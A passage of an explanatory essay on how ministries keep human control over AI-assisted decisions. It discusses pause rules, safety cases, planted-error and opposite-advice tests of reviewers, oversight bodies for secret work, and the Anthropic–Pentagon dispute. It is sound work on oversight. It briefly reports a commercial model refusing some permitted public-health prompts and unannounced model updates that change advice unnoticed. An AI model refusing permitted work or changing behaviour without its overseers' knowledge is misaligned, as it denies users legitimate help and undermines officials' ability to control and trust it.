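A State Department memo moves forward even if an office does not respond, but a ministry should not take an irreversible step proposed by an AI tool unless an authorised person has approved it.

Holding a decision for the minister is dangerous when an attack is under way and the minister is on a plane. A list of deputies helps, provided that the law lets them decide. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act offers another way to handle urgency. If a Secretary of State can't sign an interception warrant in person, a senior official may sign it, but only after the minister has personally and expressly authorised it. Normally, a judicial commissioner must also approve the warrant before it takes effect. In urgent cases, investigators can start first, and the commissioner reviews the warrant within three working days and can end it. But ending a warrant can't undo days of listening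 to the wrong person's calls, so this arrangement would not suit an air strike or an expulsion.

Someone on duty also needs the power to pause an AI tool without first proving that it is wrong. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Under a pause rule, a named officer could have suspended strikes on every target that rested on equally old records while analysts checked those records, and let other strikes continue.

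Some pauses will turn out to be false alarms, and real threats may escape during them, so the officer will hesitate to use the power, especially if a mistaken pause could end their career. The officer can use it more easily if it covers one category of proposals at a time, and if superiors judge the officer on what the evidence showed at that moment. The ministry must also say who may restart the tool, so that the decision isn't left to whoever is most impatient.

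Even in a hurry, officials can write down their own view before they see the AI's. If this takes a minute, each check in the railway case takes six minutes instead of five, and the three officials get through 30 an hour instead of 36. But the Vincennes case suggests that an early opinion can shape how people read everything that follows. A useful note would therefore also say what would prove the view wrong, for example, "Probably a fighter, but not if it keeps climbing."

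Finally, staff need to be able to work without the tool, because it may break, hackers may corrupt it, or the duty officer may pause it. The ministry can also lose its supplier. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the government barred it from military work. The Pentagon then recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it, Klare reports. To keep a manual fallback, the ministry must pay people to practise a slower method that they may never need. Staff using that method will handle far fewer cases, so the ministry should decide beforehand which work to drop.

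### Giving permission in advance

When a decision will leave no time for a person to act, an office-holder can only make it beforehand. New British prime ministers write letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government. The choices reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating and leaving it to the commander's judgement. A prime minister who orders or forbids retaliation has made the decision, even if the commander carries it out after the prime minister's death, but one who writes "use your own judgement" has given the decision to the commander. That may be reasonable when the commander is a naval officer who can be held accountable for the choice, but an AI system given the same instruction could not be held accountable.

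Advance permission keeps the decision with the minister if the law allows her to give it, she understands it, and it ties a specific action to an observable fact. She also needs a way to withdraw it in time.

| Standing instruction | Who really decides |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the ministry's own network for up to two hours if software starts erasing its files | The minister, who chose the trigger, the action and the limit |
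| Disable any foreign server that the AI tool judges to be behind an attack | Largely the AI tool, because its judgement is the trigger |
| Take whatever measures are necessary | Whoever is on duty |
| Any instruction that the minister signed unread in a pile of renewals | Whoever drafted it |

The warnings that AI sent to American cockpits fall somewhere between the first two rows. Conley described people as "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time". Releasing intelligence can expose its source, which cannot be undone. Conley's commanders kept the decision to release it if they had specified which intelligence the software could send and to whom, but they gave up much of that decision if they let the software judge what was safe to release.

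Even a precise instruction can go out of date. A minister might approve an automatic response while relations are calm, and the system might carry it out when they are tense and the other side would see it as the start of a war. Permissions should therefore expire after a few months, and a new minister should have to sign them again. A permission may lapse just when it is needed, so someone has to keep track of the expiry dates.

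### Rehearsing with the real minister

Ministries often rehearse crises with stand-ins because ministers are busy, so the minister who must approve the decision doesn't learn the procedure. Some ministers have taken part themselves. In 1983 the US Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, secretly joined Proud Prophet, a war game based on actual US war plans. The game ended in a simulated nuclear catastrophe, and the political scientist Paul Bracken later wrote that this led officials to abandon some ideas about limited nuclear strikes.

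A ministry's exercise can be much smaller. It might start at ten at night, with the real minister, legal adviser and duty officers using their usual phones. In the scenario, the AI tool recommends an action based on a six-year-old record, the legal adviser is on a flight, and a journalist wants an answer by midnight. The organisers watch whether anyone asks how old the record is, whether the deputy lawyer knows she can block the action, and whether the person who can pause the tool does so. The exercise needs a real deadline because language models in simulated crises have behaved very differently with and without one, and people may too.

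The minister gives up an evening and may look foolish in front of her staff. If she expects the results to leak, she will send a deputy or choose cautiously, so the ministry should keep her individual choices confidential while it corrects the problems. Some corrections will be routine, such as adding a second lawyer to the night rota.

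## What evidence would show that control was kept?

A ministry can use a rehearsal to find where its procedures fail. The rehearsal is much less useful to a member of parliament who asks, a year after the minister suspended the police-training money, whether the minister really made that choice. The ministry could easily reply that a human was in the loop. *Humanwashing* (2026) takes its title from the habit of offering that reassurance without evidence that the human makes any difference.

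A ministry could write an assurance case for the claim that a minister, and not an AI system, made a decision. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to evidence and states its assumptions. Engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The operator of a chemical plant cannot just promise to be careful, and writes an assurance case to convince a regulator that the plant is safe before anything has gone wrong.

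### Safety cases and their parts

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that offshore operators submit a safety case, an assurance case about safety. Each operator then had to explain why its own platform, with its particular pipes and crew, was safe enough, rather than just follow a list of rules. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges* that the case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

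The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument", backed by evidence, that something will work as intended in the setting it was meant for. The definition includes organisations, so it can cover a minister's office as well as a machine.

For example, the claim might be that the minister read the embassy's dissent before she decided. The evidence is a log showing that her account opened the two-page document at 2:10 pm, and her signature at 4:00 pm. The argument is that someone who opens a short paper almost two hours before signing has probably read it. This assumes that nobody else uses her account.

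A defeater is a fact that would undermine the claim. If the minister's private secretary opens all her papers for her, the log is still accurate but no longer supports the claim. Engineers call this an undercutting defeater. If she told a colleague at 4:05 that she had never seen the dissent, her statement contradicts the claim itself, which makes it what engineers call a rebutting defeater. A ministry can often repair an undercut claim with better evidence, such as the minister's handwritten comments on the dissent, but it must withdraw a claim that has been successfully rebutted.

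Long arguments in prose are hard to check, so engineers often draw them. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s and tried it with companies including Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace. According to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, they combined the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of everyday arguments with a method for breaking a project's goals into smaller ones. In a GSN diagram, a rectangle holds a claim, a parallelogram holds the reasoning that divides it into smaller claims, and a circle holds a piece of evidence. A hollow diamond marks an unfinished part. The 2021 standard also covers how to draw challenges to a claim, so that objections appear on the same page as the argument.

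### What governments ask for now

Britain's main text for military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually known by its number, JSP 936. It covers everything from tools that recognise objects in surveillance images to language models in personnel software. Several of its compulsory rules would help someone who wanted to know who had made a decision:

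- Documents and images must state that AI helped produce them. The directive's own foreword carries such a label.
- Teams must set out where people are involved in each agreed use of a system, and who is ultimately accountable for it.
- Teams must analyse which tasks fall to people and which to the machine, to make sure that people remain in control of the effects.
- After an update, testers must check the system's old behaviour as well as its new behaviour.
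- The board of each major branch must send a senior official a yearly statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that an auditor could check.

Two other provisions are closer to the work of a minister's office, but they are only recommendations. When AI gives "advice", teams should identify other sources of the same information to understand how much the AI may influence the recipient. A subject expert should check the output when AI supports important or risky decisions.

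The Ministry of Defence also leaves out common office tools such as Microsoft Copilot when the resulting material carries little risk. A summary for a minister may be high-risk, but an official who uses Copilot to shorten a paper is unlikely to stop and classify the risk.

The directive's cover note says it is in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools were still in development. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on these officers' work. The second part of the directive, which contains the risk assessment toolkit, was not public in 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for defence project teams. Outsiders could therefore read the ministry's requirements but not how its staff are supposed to judge whether they have met them.

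Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) interviewed officials and suppliers in late 2025 for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. Interviewees called AI assurance in defence "nascent" and "not mature", and one said colleagues saw it as "standing still and thinking about the problem". The intelligence agencies had started earlier. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has published Bailo, software that stores each AI model with a standard description, or "model card", and puts every card through a technical review and a policy review. One interviewee thought national security bodies generally did assurance well. The complaints are probably better evidence than the praise, because most people have little reason to criticise their own organisation.

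*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Defense Department, proposes organising all the evidence about a system around explicit "assurance claims" and keeping it up to date while the system is in use. The British Defence AI Centre's handbook, as summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, also treats AI risk management as continuous. CETaS (2024), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, examined AI that outside companies supply for national security, and warned of opaque supply chains and too little robust testing. Karner and colleagues report that Britain's science department wants a larger market of independent assurance firms, which it thinks could be worth £18.8 billion a year to the economy by 2035.

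Nearly all of this evidence is about whether a system works. Even if a summariser passes every test, a minister can still sign its output unread, so a ministry needs to make a separate case that people kept control of the decision.

### A case for one decision

Suppose the minister suspended the funding after an AI tool summarised sixty reports and drafted the options. The top claim is "The minister, not the AI, decided to suspend the funding." Here, "decided" means that she had effective control, which can be checked by dividing it into smaller claims.

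| Subclaim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The law gave her this decision | The statute or delegation, and her dated approval | An AI agent had already held back the money |
| Sources and dissent reached her | Links from each statement to its cable; dissents in their authors' words | The summary left out the name of the police unit |
| She had time | Delivery times, her diary and the length of the file | She was in cabinet all afternoon |
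| She could refuse at a bearable cost | A second option, ready to carry out; earlier refusals | Officials had already told the partner government |
| She judged independently | Notes she made before seeing the recommendation; tests on her office | The notes repeat the AI draft's wording |
| The record allows others to reconstruct the decision | Drafts, prompts, answers and messages saved at the time | An official asked a chatbot on his own phone and saved only the conclusion |
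| The system was the version that testers had examined | The version in the log matches the test report | The supplier changed a filter without changing the version number |

In GSN, the top claim would sit in a rectangle above seven subclaims. The parallelogram between them would contain the claim that the seven cover every way she could have lost control of the decision. A critic can challenge that claim too. If the prime minister's office had told her what to sign, all seven subclaims might still be true even though she had not made the decision.

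The top claim depends on all seven subclaims, so it is less certain than any one of them. A reader who is 95 per cent sure of each subclaim, and thinks they are independent, should be only about 70 per cent sure that all seven are true (0.95^7). One poorly supported subclaim therefore weakens the whole case, however long the case is and however strong the other six sections are.

Subclaims about refusal are easy to get wrong because staff may have a formal right to refuse that they can't use in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, and its advisers could override the result. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff formally reviewed automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits, but performance targets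 rewarded them for the number of demands they sent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats oversight as real only if staff can override the system without harming their careers.

A minister has no manager to give her a poor review, so the pressure not to refuse advice usually comes from elsewhere. If officials have prepared only one option and the ambassador has already mentioned it to the partner government, she can refuse it only by embarrassing her own side and waiting days for new work. The best evidence that she could refuse is a second option that her officials could have carried out the same evening. It also helps if she has rejected AI-drafted advice before without serious consequences for the people who had to rewrite it.

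### What a decision record can prove

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, say a log should record the model and its version, the prompts, the rules that the request triggered, how people responded, and the outcome. They add that people must be able to trace where an output came from and reject it without breaking the workflow, and that the system must not be able to act on its own output. The list is a sensible start, although their argument is conceptual and they did not test it.

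A ministry should also keep the AI answers that officials didn't use. If an official asked for the legal grounds for suspension four times and filed the fourth answer, the first three may be the most informative part of the record. Officials should save all this as they work, because a record written after a parliamentary question will tend to make the decision look more orderly than it was.

Even a complete log mostly records what the software did. It can show that a document was open on a screen for eleven minutes, but not whether the minister read it. As in the Australian visa case, logs are better evidence against a claim of control than for it. A ministry that relies on them should therefore add evidence the minister herself produced, such as a question she sent back or an option she changed.

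Records also affect how people behave. A minister who expects her opponents to read every prompt will ask fewer naive questions, or ask them on a private phone. To protect candour, the ministry can restrict who sees the log and keep it closed for a set period, but the public then has to trust the people who have access.

The version in the log matters because a supplier can change the advice by updating the model, its safety filters or its terms of use. Wei and Shu call this "version drift" and want governments to have the right to keep a chosen version and return to an older one. A ministry has to secure those rights in its contracts, and CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends that British defence contracts change to suit how AI works. Conditions can also change after testing, even if the model doesn't. If testers used cables from a quiet year and a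 war has since begun, the version number still matches, but the test report is weak evidence of how reliable today's summaries are. JSP 936 requires teams to monitor whether a system is still working in the environment for which they approved it.

### Why override rates mislead

Notes and logs provide little evidence of independent judgement. A ministry may therefore turn to its override rate, the share of AI recommendations that officials reject, because it is easy to collect and seems to show independence.

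Suppose an AI tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers catch a fifth of the errors and never reject a correct recommendation. They therefore override 20 recommendations, or 2 per cent. The other 80 errors get through, so 8 per cent of the final decisions are wrong. Offices with very different reviewers could report the same override rate.

| How often the AI is wrong | What the reviewers do | Override rate | Final decisions that are wrong |
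|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Catch a fifth of the errors | 2% | 8% |
| 2% | Catch every error | 2% | 0% |
| 10% | Reject 2% of recommendations at random | 2% | 11.6% |

In the last row, the random rejections fix about two errors but overturn about 18 good recommendations, so the ministry would have done better to accept every recommendation. Its override rate is the same as that of the perfect office above it.

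Real figures are just as hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but raises questions about how genuine the officers' own judgement is. A target for overrides would make matters worse, since officials would start rejecting good advice to meet it.

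The rate is informative only if the ministry knows when the AI was wrong. In foreign policy, the ministry often never finds out, but it can create cases whose answers it already knows.

### Planting errors

Airport security uses software called Threat Image Projection to insert fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments. The software immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. According to the EDPS, the surprise keeps screeners alert and the feedback helps them learn.

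A ministry can run a planted-error test, in which the organisers put known errors into AI outputs and count how many the reviewers catch. In a summary of embassy reports, they might change a date, attach a claim to the wrong cable, turn "the legal adviser objects" into "the legal adviser has concerns", or delete the name of a police unit. Of these errors, deletions matter most for a ministry that uses AI to summarise, and a reviewer can catch them only by opening the originals.

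If reviewers miss a share p of errors, the chance that they catch all of n planted errors is (1 − p)^n. With a true miss rate of 5 per cent, the chance that they catch all of 59 planted errors is 0.95^59, or just under 5 per cent. A ministry whose reviewers catch all 59 can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than one error in twenty, but it would need to plant far more errors to support a stronger claim.

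| Errors planted | Errors missed | Miss rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 59 | 1 | 8% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

A smaller test is enough to reveal poor review. Reviewers who catch only a fifth of errors on average would catch six or more out of ten less than 1 per cent of the time, so a ten-error test, which takes a morning, would probably expose them. A ministry that has never run such a test should start with ten errors rather than wait until it can run one with 299.

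The arithmetic holds only if each planted error is a separate trial and resembles the errors the AI really makes. If all 59 errors were wrong dates, catching them would show only that reviewers check dates. If they were all in one long paper, the test would mostly measure how one person worked that day. If six reviewers share the errors, each sees about ten, so the result measures the office's performance but reveals little about any one reviewer's. The test must also include clean summaries, because a reviewer who marked every document as faulty would score 59 out of 59.

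Senior staff need testing too. The EDPS cites a study of 27 radiologists in which wrong AI suggestions made mammogram readings less accurate at every level of experience.

People read more carefully when they know they are being tested. The X-ray software avoids this by mixing false images into ordinary work. Planting errors in a ministry's text is riskier, because a false image of a gun disappears when the screener presses a button, but a false sentence about a foreign police force could end up in a telegram. A ministry that plants errors in live work should put them only in drafts going to a reviewer. One named officer should keep the list of errors and remove them all before the paper moves on. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when. If they found out by accident, they might reasonably wonder what else in their files was false.

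This arrangement keeps planted errors away from the minister, so it never tests her. She can meet them only in an exercise, where she will be especially careful. Her result shows what she can do when she is paying attention, but a claim that she usually pays that much attention needs other evidence.

### Giving opposite advice

Planted errors show whether people notice factual mistakes. The decision whether to suspend the funding has no correct answer in the same sense, so a ministry needs another way to measure how much a recommendation influences people. In an opposite-advice test, the organisers give matched groups the same file with opposite AI recommendations and compare their decisions.

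Suppose 40 teams of officials decide the police-training case using the same cables, legal advice and dissent. The organisers randomly assign 20 teams to receive an AI recommendation to suspend the funding and 20 to receive one to continue it. Sixteen teams in the first group (80 per cent) and seven in the second (35 per cent) suspend the funding. Changing the recommendation from continue to suspend therefore raises the suspension rate by 45 percentage points.

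The estimate is rough because there were so few teams, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 72 points. But if the recommendation made no difference, a gap this large would turn up only about once in a hundred such exercises. Assuming that no team would do the opposite of the AI's recommendation, about 35 per cent of teams would suspend regardless of the recommendation, 20 per cent would continue regardless, and 45 per cent would follow the recommendation.

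Advice can change a decision without the adviser making it, so the AI did not necessarily decide for those 45 per cent. If the organisers replaced the AI with the ministry's best expert on the country, reversing her advice would probably change many teams' decisions too, and nobody would say that she had taken over the minister's job. People ask for advice so that it can influence them. An effect of zero would mean that the ministry was paying for recommendations nobody used, or that officials disliked the AI so much that they ignored it even when it was right.

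Officials lose control when AI advice influences them regardless of its quality. The EDPS describes an experiment in which the EU's Joint Research Centre came close to measuring this. In it, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with AI recommendations and some without. The recommendations came from two AI systems, only one of which had features to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This is more worrying than a large effect on their decisions would be, because it means the human check was not filtering the advice.

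A ministry can look for the same thing by adding groups to the test. Some teams could get the advice from a named human expert, which shows whether the AI influences teams more than a colleague would. Others could get a file in which one recommendation is plainly wrong. For example, it might advise continuing because "no link to the programme is known", although a cable on page nine names the unit and the date of its training. Teams are in control if they find the cable and reject the advice, even if the AI swayed them on the balanced file, but not if they follow the advice.

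The organisers should also ask every team for written reasons. If teams on both sides give confident reasons drawn from the cables and none mentions the AI, the ministry will have learned that its officials don't notice what influenced them. It could then no longer rely on a minister's written reasons as proof that she judged independently, and the worked case would lose some of its evidence.

Before the test, the ministry should write down how large an effect it would accept and for which kinds of decision. Otherwise it can explain away any result, since a 45-point effect could be described as either healthy use of expert advice or dangerous dependence.

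### Decisions that come once a decade

These tests need more decisions and more participants than serving ministers can provide. A foreign minister who makes a dozen comparable decisions a year would need almost five years to encounter 59 planted errors, and most leave office sooner. A test that divides 40 participants into groups can't rely on a country's foreign ministers, because each country has only one at a time. Officials and former ministers can stand in, but an official playing the minister doesn't face elections or pressure from allies.

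The ministry can test the common steps behind a rare decision. Its staff may review thousands of summaries a year, and many of the same people handle summaries for decisions on war and on aid. If reviewers miss a third of the deletions in routine work, they are unlikely to do better in a crisis, but good routine results are a less reliable guide to how they would perform in one. An assurance case should therefore record the conditions of each test as an assumption, so that a reader can see when a claim about a crisis rests on evidence from routine work.

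### The aircraft with a safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument that it was safe. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), by the judge who led the official review, recounts that the manufacturers took four years to write the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in it, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, with 40 per cent of the risks still open or badly handled, including the one that caused the fire.

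Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety", and the same could happen in a ministry. A central AI unit might hire consultants to write a document on human control without anyone asking the desk officers, who could have said that the AI summary usually reaches the minister twenty minutes before she has to decide. Auditors may miss this too. After the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, a former railway inspector complained that audits tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom checked what was actually happening.

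Assurance cases have a weakness because people write them to persuade. The standard calls for a "compelling" argument, and writers put the conclusion in the top box, then look for evidence to put underneath. Haddon-Cave, who has seen GSN diagrams yards long, warns that they can become self-fulfilling prophecies and that people find "false comfort in complexity". He also cites a warning from Tim Kelly, one of the researchers behind the notation, that organisations often have people who can build a case but lack people who can find the flaws in one.

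AI can write a polished, persuasive assurance case in minutes, and it can also help to criticise one. When Yu and colleagues had four language models review assurance cases, the models found real faults but sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to use. Those models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. The reviewing model should at least not be the one that summarised the cables or drafted the case.

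There is also no agreed standard for what counts as good enough. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case, but *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that objective criteria are hard to find. There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan (2016) cites studies of dangerous industries that found a lack of evidence for their effectiveness as a regulatory tool, and *Safety Cases* raises the question of which research methods could produce such evidence.

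### What the defenders say

Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable", though he had more reason than most people to give up on them. He blames the Nimrod failure on outsourcing, overlong documents and complacency. He recommended that the ministry keep the method but write the documents itself, make them short, and give a major role to the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would stop setting out to prove that something was safe. He prefers the claim that "the risks are controlled", which he takes from Kelly and his colleague John McDermid.

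This would improve the minister's case too. Officials would begin with the column of defeaters and try to show that each one was true, instead of collecting evidence that she decided. For example, they would check whether an agent touched the money first, or whether the summary left out a fact in the cables. They would list any defeaters they could not rule out on the first page. The ministry could keep one standing case for each kind of decision, containing the test results, and add one page for each important decision. Most routine approvals would not need a case.

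Defenders can also point out that the fatal Nimrod hazard was among the entries that nobody had properly closed, so a reader who started with the unfinished entries might have found it. A plain assurance that "a human takes the final decision" has no unfinished entries to check. A ministry that gives this assurance relies on much the same assumptions as one that writes a case, but it leaves them unwritten, so nobody can challenge them.

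That seems right, though it depends on having a reader who wants to find flaws, and the Nimrod safety case had no such reader. A ministry can at least find out whether it has one by using the planted-error test on the assurance case. It could give the reviewer a case that cites a test of last year's model, or a log from a day when the minister was abroad, and see whether the reviewer questions it.

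## Who can check secret work done with a company's AI?

A ministry that writes an honest assurance case for secret work may be allowed to show it to almost nobody. Suppose the minister suspended the police-training money partly because of an intercepted phone call. An ordinary member of parliament isn't allowed to read the intercept, its summary or the log of who opened the summary. If a commercial model wrote the summary, the ministry itself doesn't know how the company trained the model or what the latest update changed.

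The company may also know little about how the ministry uses its AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot directly see how the US Department of War uses its models. For a full account, an inspector would need access to both the company and the ministry, and both have reasons to refuse.

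### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks calls the use of AI in secret national security work a "double black box". *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025) describes the outer box as the traditional secrecy of this work and the inner box as AI whose workings people cannot follow. Patel (2025), reviewing Deeks's book, summarizes its question as how to hold the executive accountable for AI that it uses mostly in classified settings.

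There were ways to check secret work long before AI. A committee with clearance, for example, can call in an analyst and ask how she reached her judgement. That works less well if she can only answer that a model ranked 4,000 messages and she read the top thirty. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* points out that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink even among well-meaning officials.

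For much of a ministry's work, the inner box matters less than the metaphor suggests. An inspector can check a model's summary against the cable it came from without knowing why the model wrote it. She can't check a forecast or a risk score this way, because there is nothing to compare it with. Letting a few more people into the outer box would therefore help a lot with checking summaries and much less with checking predictions.

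In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023), Deeks proposed that Congress treat the riskiest uses of AI roughly as it treats covert action. American law requires the president to approve each covert action in a written finding and to inform the intelligence committees. The proposed statute would similarly require senior approval and notice to Congress for high-risk uses of AI.

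Requiring the president to sign for a tool in advance suits tools that leave no time for a decision later. At a talk in March 2026, reported by Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks said the United States and its allies would need to answer cyberattacks faster than people can. She added that a clash between such tools could grow into a full conflict "almost accidentally". A president who had to sign for the tool would at least have to consider that risk beforehand.

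Requiring a presidential finding suits a foreign ministry's daily work badly. No president will sign one for a tool that summarises cables, and because a finding records what somebody permitted, a committee can't use it to check whether officials later read the cables. Deeks does not rely on Congress alone, though. In *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), she argued that technology companies, among others, can partly stand in for a public that cannot see what secret agencies do. A company can't do this well if it can't see how its customer uses the product, and in 2026 one company that insisted on conditions lost its contracts.

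### Who may look inside the ministry

Inspectors general, the auditors inside American departments, probably come closest to seeing everything. They have cleared staff and a legal right to their department's records, and they report to Congress as well as to the department's head. In January 2025, the inspector general for Homeland Security found that the department had issued AI guidance but needed stronger governance to make sure it used AI responsibly and securely. A month earlier, the Justice Department's inspector general examined the FBI's adoption of AI. One difficulty was that vendors were not always open about the AI in their products.

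An inspector general's independence depends on protection from dismissal. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including those for the State and Defense departments. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. In many other countries, a ministry's internal auditors report to its top civil servant, who is often the person an unwelcome finding would embarrass.

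National auditors publish more, but they mostly examine money and management. In March 2025 the British parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that the public register of departments' algorithmic tools had only 33 entries by that January. An entry would not show whether a minister had time to read the material.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can read secret papers, but ministers may withhold some, the committee does not normally examine current operations, and the prime minister can require cuts to its reports before publication. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has a panel of technical advisers and inspectors who examine how agencies used their surveillance powers. The Dutch CTIVD reviews the country's two intelligence services, and in 2022 it ordered them to delete five bulk data sets they had kept unlawfully.

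| Body | What it can examine in government | What it can learn about the AI model | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Nearly all of one department's records and staff | What the supplier has told the department | Reports, with secret parts removed |
| National auditor | Spending and management across departments, with limits on intelligence | The same, if the department hands it over | Public reports |
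| Britain's intelligence committee | Secret papers, but few current operations | Little, unless the supplier gives evidence | Reports after the prime minister's cuts |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner, CTIVD | How agencies use surveillance powers and data | What the supplier has told the agency | Reports without the secret details |

The bodies in the last two rows of the table appear to have published few findings on the use of language models in advice to ministers, possibly in part because no single body's remit covers all of this work. In the police-training case, the Commissioner could check whether an agency lawfully intercepted the phone call. Parliament's foreign affairs committee is responsible for checking whether the minister read the evidence before suspending the money, but its members can't see the intercept.

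No one in parliament can now say whether the file on a secret decision supports the ministry's account of it. Parliament could fix this fairly easily by giving two members of the foreign affairs committee security clearance to examine one or two decisions a year with the Commissioner's inspectors. Agencies would worry about leaks, and the two members could tell their colleagues little more than whether the file supported the ministry's account.

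### What a supplier can change

None of the bodies in the table controls the supplier, which can change what a minister sees without anyone in the ministry deciding on the change. An unannounced model update is the hardest change to notice. If last month's model produced "officers of the riot squad beat detainees" and this month's produces "some officers beat detainees", both summaries are accurate, and nobody is alerted that the new one no longer names the riot squad.

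A company can restrict its AI through a contract or by training the model to refuse. A contract clause leaves the tool able to do the forbidden thing, and the ministry's lawyers can read the clause. A trained refusal is less visible. According to the court order, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result.

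Somebody can at least report a refusal. Wei and Shu describe a slower effect, in which officials and buyers adjust their expectations to whatever the main supplier's model does well. An analyst who gets poor answers from the chatbot on one subject may stop asking about it. The subject then turns up less often in submissions, and no contract term covers this effect.

The supplier can also withdraw the model or threaten to. Wei and Shu note that the possibility of withdrawal alone gives the supplier bargaining power once an office has built its routines around one product.

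### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had special versions with fewer restrictions. That autumn the Department of War asked Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

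Anthropic's argument was mainly about what the model could do safely. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it switch to another supplier if it wanted to.

The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have a say over lawful operations. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a memorandum in which his under secretary, Emil Michael, worried that the company could alter the model's guardrails and weights (the numbers that determine its answers). Michael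 also doubted whether the software would keep working, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk. It gave its offices up to 180 days, until early September, to remove Claude. The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, while Claude was in use inside the Maven targeting system. The military therefore fought for months with a product it had called a danger to national security. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

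The lawsuits have so far had different outcomes because the department relied on two different statutes. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. By then the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and argued only that it did not trust Anthropic. Responding for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

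On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation under a broader 2018 law, a ruling that Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Anthropic had said it had no back door or "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". The company's good intentions made no difference under that law. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and did not cover restrictions that a contractor imposed honestly and openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

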